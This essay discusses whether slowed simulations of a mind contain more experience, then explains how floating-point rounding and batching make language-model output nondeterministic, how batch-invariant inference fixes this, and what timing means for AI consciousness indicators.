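Mogensen's main example is a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record all her neural activity from birth, down to the molecules, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. Each simulation performs the same computations, but one takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that the simulated people are conscious.

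Many people have the intuition that all these lives contain the same amount of good and bad experience. If that is right, the best explanation seems to be that subjective duration is what counts. Mogensen accepts this inference but questions the intuition, and considers two arguments for the intuition.

One argument holds that a slowed life and an unslowed one must be equally good because nobody living them could tell them apart. But it is unclear what this means for experiences that take time. Someone who has one minute of pain and a false memory of five earlier minutes of it may be unable to tell this from six minutes of pain, but only during the last minute. To rule out this case, we have to compare the experiences moment by moment, which requires a rule for pairing the moments.

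Suppose Simone lives for 80 years and a copy lives through the same life in 40. If we pair moments by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, because after twenty years Simone is 20 and the copy has reached Simone's fortieth birthday. The lives match perfectly if we pair moments by subjective time, but then we have assumed that subjective time is the right measure.

Suppose instead that two experiences count as indistinguishable if at least one pairing of their moments makes them match. Mogensen imagines a mind that exists for one second, in constant pain, with a memory of only a few milliseconds. If the same mind existed for two seconds, pairing each moment t of the shorter experience with moment 2t of the longer one would match the two perfectly. But the two-second pain is surely worse, so indistinguishable experiences can differ in how bad they are.

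This refutes the general principle, but how it bears on Simone depends on what the mind does during the extra second. If it keeps running at the same speed, it goes through twice as many internal steps in two seconds as in one, and someone who measures suffering by counting steps will agree that it suffers twice as much. If the two-second mind is the one-second mind run at half speed, it goes through the same steps, and whether it suffers more is the question in dispute. A mind whose state doesn't change at all is a harder case. It takes no steps, so counting steps would imply that it feels no pain, however long it lasts. *The Subject in Subjective Time* lists static states among its unsolved problems.

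The other argument is that every run performs the same computation. It had appeared in the online discussion that Tomasik started, where Pablo Stafforini suggested that a faster computer changes only the density of the pain, not its quantity, because the program is the same. Tomasik agreed that if happiness takes an algorithm of 20 steps, those steps matter equally at any speed.

Mogensen's reply draws on van Gelder's complaint that computational models leave out real time. Since experience unfolds in time, such a model is incomplete, and we can't infer that time is irrelevant because the model omits it. This is a good answer to that inference, but it does not show that clock time *is* relevant. A supporter of equal amounts could also use a complete description, dy/dt = F(y)/k, which includes the speed of every process. The equation gives both the clock time and the subjective time of each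 run, but does not determine which of them to add pain over.

### What happens between the steps

A processor with a lowered clock rate spends the extra time waiting between steps. A commenter on Mogensen's summary thinks these waits matter no more than periods of unconsciousness.

If that is right, the fast and slow simulations of Simone contain the same amount of experience even when measured by clock time, because the slow one's extra hours contain no experience. Mogensen allows for something like this in a footnote, noting that if experience has gaps, the copies' experiences may not take up different amounts of time. But a brain whose signals all slowed down would have no such gaps, so by clock time it would have more pain than a simulation that took equally long because it waited between steps.

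If experience instead continues during the waits, halting the computer for a year during a headache would add a year of pain without any further computation.

### A life in an arcade

*The Subject in Subjective Time* defends counting by subjective time with an example from the television series *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade and learn that your whole life was a game called Roy, which took a few minutes. The essay compares three games that last equally long by the clock. In the first, your brain runs so fast that you experience decades of life. In the second, you have a few minutes of ordinary experience, which is as pleasant on average as the first. In the third, you also have only a few minutes of experience, but you wake with false memories of decades.

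Measured by the clock, the fast life contains no more wellbeing than the few ordinary minutes, and when you wake, it seems just like the life you falsely remember. Yet it appears to matter far more than either. The author feels this most strongly about suffering, and could not accept half a second of agony that felt like a million years instead of a full second of agony at normal speed.

The author admits that this conviction needs a justification, and offers one based on whom experiences happen to. If people are only containers for wellbeing, it is natural to add up their wellbeing over clock time. If wellbeing matters because it matters *to* someone, we should add it up over "units of subject":

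∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

T′(t) is the rate at which the subject unfolds. The author identifies it with the pace of the processes that set subjective time. For a uniform slowdown it is 1/k, which cancels the extra factor of k, so every run of Simone's life has the same total. This argument works only if those processes are the subject. Mogensen suggested to the author that people might be their feelings instead of their thoughts, in which case the pace of thought would not measure how much of the subject there was.

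The author also replies that nobody measures physical events in the brain by adding up snapshots. If a brain processes a million hormone molecules in an hour and a slowed one takes a thousand hours to process the same number, both have processed the same amount of hormone. But some measures in biology do add up snapshots. Pharmacologists often express a patient's exposure to a drug as its concentration added up over time, so the same concentration for twice as long is twice the exposure. The hormone comparison would help only if we already knew that pain was like the number of molecules and not like the exposure.

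Jason Schukraft, who has studied how to compare the welfare of different animals, argues that how long a pain feels should matter more than how long it lasts, just as what matters about an electric shock is how bad it feels, not its voltage. Mogensen answers that the voltage corresponds to how long your hand stays on a hot stove, while how bad the shock feels corresponds to how long the burning sensation lasts, which a clock can measure.

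Mogensen has no proof that clock time is the right measure, and presents his paper as a challenge to find a better account of felt duration. He gives a 10 to 30 percent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way, while Schukraft gives 70 percent. Mogensen's doubts are mostly about whether such differences matter, not whether they exist.

### Same in kind, same in amount

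If organizational invariance holds across speeds, Simone and each of her copies have qualitatively identical experiences at every corresponding stage of their lives. These experiences could still differ in amount. Two copies of Simone running side by side would also have identical experiences, but if both had a headache, it would be natural to say that the two headaches contain twice as much pain as one.

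Under Chalmers's invariance principle, functional isomorphs would share every quality of experience, including any phenomenal duration of the sort Lee rejects. If such a quality existed and determined the amount of experience, the six-week headache would contain exactly as much pain as the one-hour original. Without it, someone can accept the principle in full, agree that the slowed person has the same mind and the same kind of headache, and still hold that six weeks of it is a thousand times as much pain.

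## How batching and rounding order change a language model's output

In Mogensen's example, every simulation of Simone's life performs the same computation, whether it takes an hour or decades. Servers that run large language models often don't repeat a computation exactly, even when given the same text. Rounding can change the last digits of a sum, depending partly on how busy the server is, and these small differences can lead to a different answer.

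A language model produces one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. The server picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The lower the temperature, the more often it picks the top-scoring token. When engineers set the temperature to zero, it always does. This is *greedy decoding*, and since it leaves nothing to chance, the same prompt should always give the same text.

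### Sums that depend on their order

Every logit comes from a long series of sums, many of them with thousands of terms. Computers do this arithmetic with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. The 16-bit format *bfloat16*, common in language models, keeps only eight binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. So the grouping matters:

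(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

More precise formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. In one example, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different results, although the exact total is zero. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 account by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab of why language models give inconsistent answers.

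Many routines add in a 32-bit format and round to bfloat16 only at the end, so order matters less often. But if one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the sums still round to 256 and 258.

### From a busy server to a different word

A server usually processes several people's requests together in a *batch*, because its graphics processors (GPUs) have many cores that would otherwise sit idle. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size changes with the load.

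The batch size affects how the cores divide each sum. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give an example with two cores and a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in its batch, the routine splits it so that both cores have work. One core computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the routine adds the two results. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work without splitting, so each core takes whole rows and adds each row's numbers from left to right. With the numbers 256, 1, 1 and 1, and rounding to bfloat16 after every addition, the split row gives 258 and the unsplit row gives 256. The exact sum is 259.

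Other people's requests affect this sum only through the amount of work they add, which determines how the routine divides the row. Their words are not part of the sum. The same thing happens in matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a model's computing time, and in *attention*, the operation that uses earlier tokens to compute the next one.

These differences pass from layer to layer until they reach the logits. The top token usually leads by too wide a margin for them to change which token ranks first, but they can when the top two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same model with the same prompt, "have" had 46.65 percent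 and "know" 46.64 percent.

Once the texts differ by a token, the model has a different input for every later step, so the next differences no longer come from rounding alone. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most of them stopped matching almost at once. (That comparison seems to go position by position, so a single extra word would make the rest count as different even if the wording stayed the same.)

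Rounding is more likely to change a long answer because it contains more near-ties between candidate tokens. If rounding has a one in a thousand chance of changing each token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of staying the same, and a 10,000-token answer has less than a one in 20,000 chance.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

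All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended after Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918, and just before his birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 texts must have diverged later, at other near-ties between possible next tokens.

Batching sometimes changes a model's answers or actions as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Changing only the load changed the model's answer to 33 of them, or 2.5 percent. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) gave a model 188 requests that required calling another program. Changing the batch's shape changed the call in two cases, so an AI agent could take a different action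 because of who else was using the server.

### Why this is usually not a race

A common explanation is that the order in which the cores finish varies. Suppose three cores hold the numbers 256, 1 and 1, and each adds its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes. If the core with 256 finishes last, the total is 258. If it finishes first or second, rounding makes the total 256. In this kind of operation, called an *atomic add*, the hardware ensures that every number is added but doesn't fix the order, so a tiny delay in one core can change the result.

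Yuan and colleagues attribute differences in a model's output to the order of additions, which they say depends on how the processor schedules its threads (parallel streams of instructions). Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit. The routines that a language model uses to produce text rarely contain atomic adds. When a sum is split among cores, the final addition waits for all the partial results and adds them in a fixed order, so a slow core delays the total without changing it.

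The disagreement doesn't undermine Yuan and colleagues' measurements, because they compared different batch sizes and hardware instead of repeating a run under identical conditions.

Timing still matters outside the routines because a request's arrival time determines which batch it joins. If a server ran at half speed while requests kept arriving at the usual rate, its batches would usually grow, which could change the order in which it adds numbers. If requests also arrived at half the usual rate, the batches could stay the same.

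Identical runs sometimes give different results. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt by itself on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with greedy decoding, and in one setup four runs produced two different texts. At the 280th token, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. That difference of 0.125 is the smallest possible between bfloat16 numbers of that size. The problem disappeared when they switched off the default attention routine, though they don't claim to know whether that routine contained a race. Races are more common in training, where *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a Chinese AI laboratory, identifies atomic adds as a frequent source of inconsistent results.

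### Precision and reasoning

Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding to test four models under twelve conditions each, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, was the least consistent. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve conditions, or nearly three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

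Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points on the same problems. Long answers probably explain only part of the difference, since Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens are often very close in probability in reasoning models.

A 32-bit format removes most of the inconsistency. On 500 other mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of the reasoning model's answers with bfloat16 differed at some point between conditions, compared with 2.2 percent with the 32-bit format. But calculating and storing everything in 32 bits doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose *LayerCast*, which stores a model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4 percent of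 answers differ.

Greater precision makes swaps rarer without ruling them out, because the order of additions still varies.

The large swings in accuracy also depend on using few problems and taking one greedy answer to each. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at random and averaged 64 attempts at the competition problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across conditions was less than one point for every model and format. Rounding seems to affect which answer a model gives on a particular occasion much more than how good it is at mathematics.

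### More GPUs and different experts

Large models often need several GPUs, and each may calculate part of the same sum. One GPU might add eight numbers from left to right. Two GPUs would add four numbers each and then combine the results, while four GPUs would add two each. The order of addition therefore depends on the number of GPUs, even if the batch stays the same.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the same prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs each time. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B on competition problems varied by more than 4 percent. Their solution is to add in pairs, always following the same tree:

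((x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + x₄)) + ((x₅ + x₆) + (x₇ + x₈))

With two GPUs, only the last addition combines numbers from different GPUs, while with four GPUs, the last three additions do. The additions happen in the same order in both cases, so the result is the same.

Rounding can have a larger effect inside a *mixture-of-experts* model, where many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small numerical difference can make the router select entirely different experts. When experts' scores are nearly tied, rounding can therefore send a token through different weights before the model has computed any logits. The model that wrote about Feynman is of this type, so changes of expert may explain some of the variation among its 80 texts.

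Xin and colleagues explain that the experts' calculations can also depend on the batch because serving programs choose the settings for these calculations according to the number of tokens in it. In one model they tested, 18 settings all gave identical results, but in an attention routine, changing one setting altered 31 of 32 probabilities. They found nothing in the source code that would have predicted which settings would give identical results, so engineers have to test them.

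### Making the output repeatable

Engineers want repeatable output for debugging, comparing models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. One program typically generates the answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the model. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard settings, the two programs agreed exactly on only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab reports a training run in which the rewards collapsed partway through because of such differences. Making the two programs agree exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

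Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is *batch invariance*, which means that a request's numerical result does not depend on the other requests in the batch. A batch-invariant routine adds each request's numbers in the same order every time. In the example with 256, 1, 1 and 1, it could always split the row, giving 258 for a batch of any size. The result is repeatable but still not exact. Always splitting the row also adds unnecessary work when the batch is large, but never splitting it would leave cores idle when the batch is small.

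Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. The usual routines divide the earlier tokens into enough parts to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250 on a lightly loaded server and two of 500 on a heavily loaded one. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead of their number. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

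With these routines, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 completions of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds with the routines and 26 without them.

The two best-known open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in its normal mode and one in its deterministic mode. The deterministic mode at first excluded mixture-of-experts models and ran on only one or two GPUs. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It lists many tested models, including several mixture-of-experts models, and the feature now adds numbers from different GPUs in a fixed order.

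Both programs can also repeat random sampling if the user supplies a seed, which fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens. The logits still have to match, because a small change in the probabilities can move the boundary between two tokens past the random number and change which token is picked.

Gond and colleagues object that everyone in a batch pays for one person's request. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch slowed to 415. They propose checking only the requests that need it:

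1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, with whatever batches occur.
2. It recalculates those tokens together in a pass of fixed size, in which the order of additions is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recalculated token at that point, and continues from there.

The server generated 911 tokens per second with one request in eleven checked this way. It regenerated at most 11 percent of the tokens when every request needed checking.

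Others keep the fast routines and control their inputs. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to 256 places with dummy tokens so that the batch size never changes. This works well on a busy server but wastes most of the computation when only one request is active. Qi and colleagues also fix the batch size and the space each request occupies in the batch, and report that their method is more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, lets the batch vary but stops it from affecting which routines and settings the server uses.

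| System | Measurement | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's routines | 1,000 short completions | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode in 2025 | Average over several workloads | 1.34 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | One token for each of 32 requests | 4.6 times |
| CoRun | One token for each of 32 requests | 1.7 times |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes in 2026 | Time per token, several workloads | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
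| Detent | Time per token, several workloads | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, and each new system's developers measured it themselves, so the figures don't reliably rank the systems. They suggest that most of the early slowdown came from inefficient routines rather than from repeatability itself. *DeepSeek-V4* likewise claims "minimal performance overhead" for DeepSeek's own batch-invariant routines.

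The guarantees remain narrow. CoRun's covers a single GPU type, software version, number format and number of GPUs. If an operator switches to newer GPUs, the same prompt may produce a different text, though the new server will then produce that text every time.

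## Which timing differences alter a language model's organization

A busy server delays a language model's tokens and may also add the model's numbers in a different order. The delay alone doesn't change the text. The table shows what several timing differences can do under greedy decoding if nothing else changes.

| Difference | Text the model receives | Order of additions | Can the output change? |
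|---|---|---|---|
| Every token takes ten times as long, in the same batches | Same | Same | No |
| One of several GPUs is slow and the others wait for it | Same | Same | No |
| The user replies after a week instead of a minute | Same | Same | No |
| The same delay, with a timestamp on each message | Different | Same | Yes |
| More strangers' requests join the batch | Same | May differ | Yes, at near-ties |

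### Slower tokens, same numbers

A language model computes its logits, z, from its weights and the text so far:

z = f(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and time does not appear. If a server does the same arithmetic but takes 200 milliseconds per token instead of 20, every computed value stays the same, and so do the dependencies among the components that Chalmers's definition of functional organization requires.

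The slowdown can also be uneven. One token can take 20 milliseconds and the next three seconds, because each calculation starts only when the numbers it needs are ready. A text model with fixed arithmetic requires only that its calculations keep their causal order, which is the least demanding requirement on timing. A brain slowed this unevenly would soon behave differently.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model does no computing while it waits for a user. It can't distinguish a sentence typed over ten minutes from one pasted in a second. While it writes, it could in principle estimate the elapsed time by multiplying the number of tokens by the usual time per token. At 0.02 seconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. If the server ran ten times slower, the answer would take 100 seconds, but the estimate would still be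 10 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of estimate by showing six models 300 pairs of answers of very different lengths and asking which answer in each pair had taken longer to write. They told the models that the same system had written both at a constant speed. Accuracy ranged from 67 to 92 percent, and rose to at least 93 percent when the prompt included token counts. In another test, where the prompt included time logs that contradicted the lengths, the reasoning model QwQ-32B followed the logs 99 percent of the time, while the small model Qwen-2.5-7B did so only 27 percent of the time.

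The language models that Wang and colleagues tested inferred durations from the text of other conversations, and running the models on a slower server would not have changed their answers. The paper concludes that language models can perceive the passage of time, but "perceive" seems too strong for this kind of inference.

### An unlisted input

With ordinary batching, the logits also depend on the shape of the batch, b:

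z = f(x₁, …, xₙ; b)

The batch size b isn't listed among the model's inputs, and it changes whenever other users' requests arrive or finish. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the fast routines they used give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. According to Xin and colleagues, the batch affects the choice of routine through only a few values. If one user's request arrives a tenth of a second earlier, the batch might grow from 16 requests to 17, and the model might then choose differently between two nearly tied tokens in another user's answer.

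The two runs then have different functional organizations at the grain of single additions, because a split routine stores partial sums that an unsplit routine never computes. The principle of organizational invariance covers only systems that share an organization, so at this grain it would imply neither that the runs had the same experiences nor that their experiences differed, supposing the model had any.

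On this view, a conversation's organization changes whenever the server switches routines, usually without changing the text. The server would be a real version of the switch in Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. If the two routines produced different experiences, those experiences could alternate many times within a paragraph without any sign in the text.

This reading also treats an organization as a property of a single run, whereas Chalmers's dependency relations include what a system *would* do in other circumstances. The server split the sum when it was quiet but would have left it whole if it had been busy, and the reverse is true of the other run. The two runs therefore have different organizations only if the system excludes the program that chooses the routine.

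Alternatively, the runs might share an organization when described less precisely, and differ only by noise. Chalmers says that small changes to his definition would cover probabilistic automata. One could therefore describe the model's internal values only to within the rounding error and give each possible next token a probability. On this reading, organizational invariance implies the same experiences until the first different token, after which the runs are no longer in corresponding states.

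These probabilities are a problem because they depend on traffic. Suppose the tokens "know" and "have" are nearly tied, and the model picks "know" in batches of up to 16 requests and "have" in larger ones. If 95 percent of batches are that small at night and 20 percent at noon, the probability of "know" falls from 95 percent at night to 20 percent at noon, though the weights are the same. If the probabilities are part of the model's organization, the model has a different organization at night than at noon. A defender could reply that the organization determines only that the two tokens are nearly tied, and that whatever breaks the tie is noise.

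A third option is to count the server's scheduler, the program that decides which requests to process together, as part of the system. Request arrival times are then inputs to that system. Both runs have the same organization but receive different inputs and go through different states, so organizational invariance does not imply that their experiences match.

That system also contains everyone else's conversations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that GPU clusters often interweave the computations for many chats. Even if each chat would give rise to consciousness when run alone, he thinks it unclear whether the same holds when they are interwoven. Two simulated people in one event queue counted as separate organizations because neither person's state depended on the other's, but chats in a batch aren't quite independent. If a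 stranger's answer runs ten tokens longer, the batch stays larger for ten more steps, which could change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks in your chat.

Such a slight dependency is a poor reason to treat the chats as one organization. People in a small room warm each other, and warmth changes the speed of their neurons, but their brains remain separate. Chalmers likewise separates the environment's contribution to a mind from that of its internal organization. It seems best to include the program that chooses the routine in the organization, treat the batch's shape as an input, and exclude the other chats. The two runs then have the same organization, just as a brain has the same organization on hot and cold days.

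Where the boundary lies may also depend on what a user is talking to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists candidates from a paper by Chalmers, including the model, the hardware that runs it, and a virtual thread. The scheduler most naturally belongs to the hardware. If a thread can continue on another machine with different traffic, the batch is part of its surroundings. Congdon finds the question of what a user is talking to interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end.

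### What batch invariance removes

Batch-invariant routines make f(x₁, …, xₙ; b) the same for every b, which leaves no batch noise to explain. On a given server, the scheduler and other users' requests can affect when a conversation's tokens appear, but not which tokens appear. All three readings then lead to the same answer about whether two such runs compute the same thing.

The problem can return when a conversation moves to a different machine, because two servers may add numbers in different orders, even if each server's order is fixed. The resulting differences can't be due to traffic. Either the servers have different organizations, or the organization is too coarse to include such details of their arithmetic. The second is more plausible, since it would be strange if replacing a GPU gave a model a new organization while leaving nearly every answer as good as before.

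Many deployed models may still have the original problem. Gond and colleagues suggested in January 2026 that the overhead of batch-invariant routines may be why operators use repeatable inference mainly for debugging and verification.

### Rounding differences and neural noise

Rounding differences resemble the jitter in neurons' spike times in that both are small, usually harmless, and sometimes decisive. Raising a logit by 0.125, the size of the change in an earlier example, multiplies its token's odds against another token by

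e^0.125 ≈ 1.13

at a temperature of 1, which is enough to alter the greedy choice only at a near-tie. *MarginGate* (2026) proposes a way of making output repeatable in which small margins trigger the checking.

Chalmers uses his point about neural noise to answer the worry that chaotic processes might amplify microscopic differences in a simulated brain. He says the simulation only has to do what the person might have done with slightly different noise. The same reply works for rounding differences in a language model if the model's abilities stay the same. Each of the 80 greedy answers about Richard Feynman is one the model might have given under different server traffic.

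Unlike a neuron's jitter, rounding errors usually repeat exactly if the text and the batch are the same, so someone who controlled the traffic could in principle control which token the model picks in a near-tie. Greedy decoding also lets a tiny difference between logits determine the whole token, whereas in a brain many noisy neurons can contribute to one response, and some of their errors cancel out.

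Sampling tokens at random adds far more noise than rounding does. In the earlier example of two runs that ranked "know" and "have" differently, two independent draws from the first run's probabilities would produce different tokens about 56 percent of the time. With suitably matched random numbers, switching from one run's probabilities to the other's would change the token only about 3 percent of the time. If two different sampled answers can come from the same organization, there is little reason to treat a rounding difference as a change in organization.

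### Speech models and agents with time limits

Some systems built from language models receive information about elapsed time. A *full-duplex* speech model listens and speaks at once. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, processes sound in frames of 80 milliseconds. Silence takes up frames too, so an 800-millisecond pause reaches the model as ten frames. A text model receives no input during a pause between messages.

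Suppose a slow computer takes 100 milliseconds to process each 80-millisecond frame of speech. After a minute of speech, it is 15 seconds behind. If it processes every frame in order, it computes the same values for a given recording as a fast computer would. But a live speaker will respond to the long silences, which changes the model's later input. Campero and colleagues note that the traditional definition of an algorithm excluded this kind of interaction, in which later inputs may depend on earlier outputs. The computer could keep up by dropping every fifth frame, but the model would then receive an 800-millisecond pause as 640 milliseconds.

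An agent that acts in a changing environment can miss a deadline on a slower server even if its computation is exactly the same. If it writes 2,000 tokens before each move, it needs 40 seconds at 0.02 seconds per token and 100 seconds at 0.05. With a limit of 60 seconds, it moves in time only on the faster server.

In Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta published in 2025, simulated time passes while an agent thinks. GPT-5, set to high reasoning, had the best overall score, 42 percent, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Wang and colleagues built *BombRush*, a navigation task with increasing time pressure, and report that models changed how deeply they reasoned and how they made decisions. The server's speed affects the results if a benchmark uses a real clock, but not if it adds a fixed amount of simulated time per token.

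Agents also need to know when their information is out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from stock markets to archival records. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier result or by looking the answer up again. Each has three versions, in which the user waits a short, medium or long time before asking. At least five people judged which of the two they preferred in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference.

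Each agent's score was the average of its accuracy on cases where people wanted a new lookup and its accuracy on cases where they didn't. An agent that always looks again gets 100 percent on the first group and zero on the second, so it scores 50, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, models also scored about 50. They could hardly react to the delay, because the three versions of a conversation then contain the same text.

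Even with timestamps, no model Cheng and colleagues tested scored above 65 percent. Prompts that explained the task helped most models only a little, while further training worked better. So including timestamps in the text doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well.

Adding a timestamp to a language model's text changes its input but not its organization. *ChronoState* (2026) instead supplies the elapsed time as a number through a hidden channel, separate from the visible prompt. By Chalmers's definition, this changes the organization, because the system's later states can depend on a new input. If a model receives the elapsed time in either way, slowing the server can change what it computes, unless the clock slows by the same factor.

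### Timing indicators for consciousness

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical framework for weighing evidence about consciousness in AI systems and animals. It combines 13 perspectives on consciousness, each of which treats some of 20 general features as evidence. To judge whether a system has those features, experts rate it on 206 more specific indicators, ten of which concern timing or continuity.

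| Indicator | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|
| Coupling | Whether internal states synchronize with the rhythm of a stimulus the system attends to |
| Time-sensitive node computations | Whether the timing of inputs and activations affects what individual units compute |
| Continuous information | Whether the system receives a nearly continuous stream of input |
| Continuous change representation | Whether it represents changes as smooth and not as separate steps |
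| Time-gated learning | Whether it learns or updates during particular windows of time |
| Time-ordering | Whether it represents which events came earlier |
| Temporal-pattern learning | Whether it learns recurring sequences |
| Trace conditioning | Whether it learns to link two stimuli with a gap between them |
| Anticipation gradient | Whether anticipation builds up as an expected event approaches |
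| Self-sustained activity | Whether activity continues after its trigger ends |

None of these definitions specifies a number of seconds, so slowing a system and its inputs uniformly should leave every rating unchanged. A partial slowdown could change several ratings. For example, a system whose internal rhythm matches a flickering light would fail the coupling test if only the system slowed down and its rhythm no longer matched the light's.

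Applying the indicators to a text model requires deciding what counts as time. The model receives tokens in order, which may be enough for time-ordering and temporal-pattern learning. It is less clear whether a gap of fifty tokens counts as a "temporal gap" in trace conditioning. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that experts' theoretical views can influence how they rate some indicators.

Several of the ten seem relevant to *temporal integration*, a broader feature that consists of combining past and present information across different timescales. The framework's version of integrated information theory treats this feature as strong support for consciousness. Its version of attention schema theory, which says that consciousness comes from a system's model of its own attention, treats it as moderate support. The electromagnetic perspective depends most on a different feature, fields that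 arise from the synchronized activity of a system's parts. A simulation that stores its timing as data need not produce such fields.

Another indicator is whether a system responds differently to the same stimulus in different contexts. The variation must be "meaningful", and a difference caused by other users' traffic hardly seems meaningful. It would also be odd to treat installing a new addition routine as evidence for or against consciousness.

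Shiller and colleagues collected ratings of the language models of 2024, humans, chickens and ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, and they plan to assess newer systems. A full-duplex speech model could score differently from a text model on coupling and continuous information, even if similar networks produced the words in both.
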